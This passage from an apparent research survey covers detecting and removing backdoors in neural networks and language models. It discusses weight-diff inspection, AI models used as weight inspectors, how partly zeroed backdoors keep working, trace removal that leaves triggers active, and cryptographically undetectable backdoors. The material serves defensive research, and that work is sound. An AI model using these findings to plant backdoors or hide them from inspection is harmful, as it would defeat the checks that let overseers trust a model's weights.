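The adapters' backdoors worked, but the adapters changed only the attention modules, so the half of the page about the last MLP was empty. Bulut then ran the base and fine-tuned models on six example tasks without the trigger and gave Astra a list of the differences. With this list, Astra flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models. It had flagged 40 of the fully fine-tuned models from the weights. A simple script that read the original page also caught 40, but it flagged 26 clean models. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method.

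### Inspecting without a reference model

If a defender suspects that the pretraining data was poisoned, they have no earlier clean weights to subtract. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the weights alone, without subtracting earlier ones, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random, depending on the model.

Microsoft's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) does better without a reference, but on the narrower problem of detecting backdoors that an attacker writes directly into a few neurons. The researchers combined five measurements of individual neurons into one detector, trained it on 151 models and tested it on 66 others. It flagged 91.4% of the 35 edited models and 9.7% of the 31 clean ones. All the edited models in both sets were variants of three base models with the same kind of edit. The result therefore provides little evidence about backdoors from poisoned data, which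 can extend across most of a network.

The researchers also gave two language models the full weights of 217 models, one at a time, and let them run each one. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56% of the edited models and called 41% of them clean. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited models and called none of them clean, but it also called no unedited model clean and gave no verdict on 99% of the unedited models. Opus sometimes treated finding nothing as showing that nothing was there, while Astra's answers kept the two separate.

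In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra read the raw weights of small language models without running any code. It flagged a model poisoned during its original training in all ten runs, but flagged a model poisoned by later fine-tuning in only seven of ten. The researchers think the later poisoning was harder to see because it made small changes across all the weights. Astra never found the trigger or described the behaviour.

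### What an inspection would find in a treated model

None of these studies inspected a model after a defender had tried to remove its backdoor. The toy network shows why results from untreated models may not carry over to treated ones. Suppose the reference is the network before poisoning, when the sticker detector's weights $w$ and $v$ were both 0.

| Toy network | Change on the input side | Change on the output side |
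|---|---|---|
| Untreated backdoor | Responds to stickers | Lowers the stop-sign score |
| Zeroed, $v=0$ | Responds to stickers | None |
| Zeroed, $w=0$ | None | Lowers the stop-sign score |
| Zeroed, both | None | None |
| Repurposed for triangles, $w=0$ | Responds to triangles | Lowers the stop-sign score |

The network keeps half of the old backdoor whether $v$ or $w$ is 0. An input-side method like Khilar's would find the sticker response that remains when $v$ is 0 but miss what remains when $w$ is 0. A method that reads only output directions would do the opposite.

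Some of Khilar's results show the same problem in real models. Resetting every weight that the scan reads to its original value removed the whole trace from those weights, but the ASR was still 97%. Conversely, when Khilar, playing the attacker, retrained the early layers of one Qwen model on clean data, the model lost its backdoor, but the scan still identified its trigger. A trace is therefore good evidence that someone trained the model on a trigger, but the defender has to run the model to learn whether the trigger still works.

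Inspecting an untreated model's weights can thus support the claim that it responds to a trigger, especially if the defender then tests the suspected trigger. Finding nothing is useful evidence only about the kinds of backdoor that the method has caught before. If one in 100 updates contained Bulut's redirect, then at the measured rates a clean verdict would lower the chance that an update contained it from 1% to about 0.15%.

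A treated model starts with a much higher risk, since the defender knows that it had a backdoor. If the chance that some of it survived is 50%, the same clean verdict lowers that chance only to about 13%. This holds only if the treatment didn't make the backdoor harder to read. When Bulut deleted from the 47 pages the rows that showed the redirect, Astra flagged none of the pages, although all 47 models still had working backdoors.

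For a zeroed model, a defender can also confirm that the edit removed the chosen direction, but not that no other direction responds to the trigger. Using the same scan to choose the edit and to check it is risky. If an edit makes $\Delta W\,x_l(k)$ zero for the suspected token, that token's raw score will be zero in the next scan even if the backdoor still works through other tokens.

Khilar used the tokens the scan had found to edit 17 backdoored models. The edits lowered the average attack success rate from 100% to 14%, and 14 of the models passed every test of behaviour and ordinary ability. The reported results don't include a second scan, so it's unknown whether one would have picked out the three models that failed. For six of the triggers, deleting the token from the prompt worked about as well as editing the weights.

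Repurposed models are harder to inspect because the treatment adds new functions to the same units. A difference from the original model could be a remnant of the backdoor, part of the repair or both. A clean model that had gone through the same retraining would be a better reference, but none of these studies tried this. A defender also can't show that a unit has lost its old function by confirming that it has a useful new one. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026) describes a small edit that made a model much better at mathematics. In a single demonstration, the researchers fitted a second behaviour into the same weights, so that the model wrote a harmless marker on selected prompts and rarely on others.

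The closest tests of treated models are Zhong and Raghunathan's experiments on three models after unlearning. Their monitor flagged 91% of the conversations about forgotten material in one model, 95% in another and 36% in the third, Zephyr-RMU. Steering Zephyr-RMU along the directions found in its weight difference restored 77% of its original performance on a test of hazardous biology, so the model flagged least often had kept much of what it was supposed to forget. These experiments involved suppressed knowledge rather than trigger responses, but they show that a low flag rate is poor evidence of removal.

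### Showing that no trigger exists

A proof that no trigger exists has to cover every possible trigger, so it must first limit what counts as one. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, do this for small networks that classify handwritten digits. They ask whether any patch of a given size, placed in the same position on every image, could make the network assign at least 90% of images to a chosen class.

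Pham and Sun repeatedly draw five random images and try to prove that no single patch works on all of them. A patch that works on 90% of images would work on all five with probability $0.9^5$, or about 59%. If such a patch existed, the proofs could succeed at most 41% of the time, so a much higher success rate is strong evidence against one. For one class in a network with three small hidden layers, 95 rounds were enough. The result doesn't cover larger patches or triggers that change from image to image. The method also found working triggers in some networks that nobody had backdoored, so requiring that no trigger exist can be too strict even for a clean network.

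Even with full access to the weights, deciding whether a network has a trigger is hard in general. In *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, Wurm (2026) proves that the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete for ReLU networks when each part of the trigger must come from a fixed list of values. That is one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than checking that small changes to an input can't alter the answer, because a single trigger must work on all the inputs. This is a worst-case result, so particular networks may still be easy to check.

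*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that, under cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can also build some backdoors into simple networks so that no efficient inspection can distinguish these networks from clean ones. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) conjecture that the same is possible for modern image classifiers.

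Backdoors from poisoned data may be easier to deal with. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attacker can install a backdoor only if training learns the rule that separates triggered inputs from ordinary ones. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat that training and learn the rule too. But those examples must include triggered inputs, which the weights alone don't supply.
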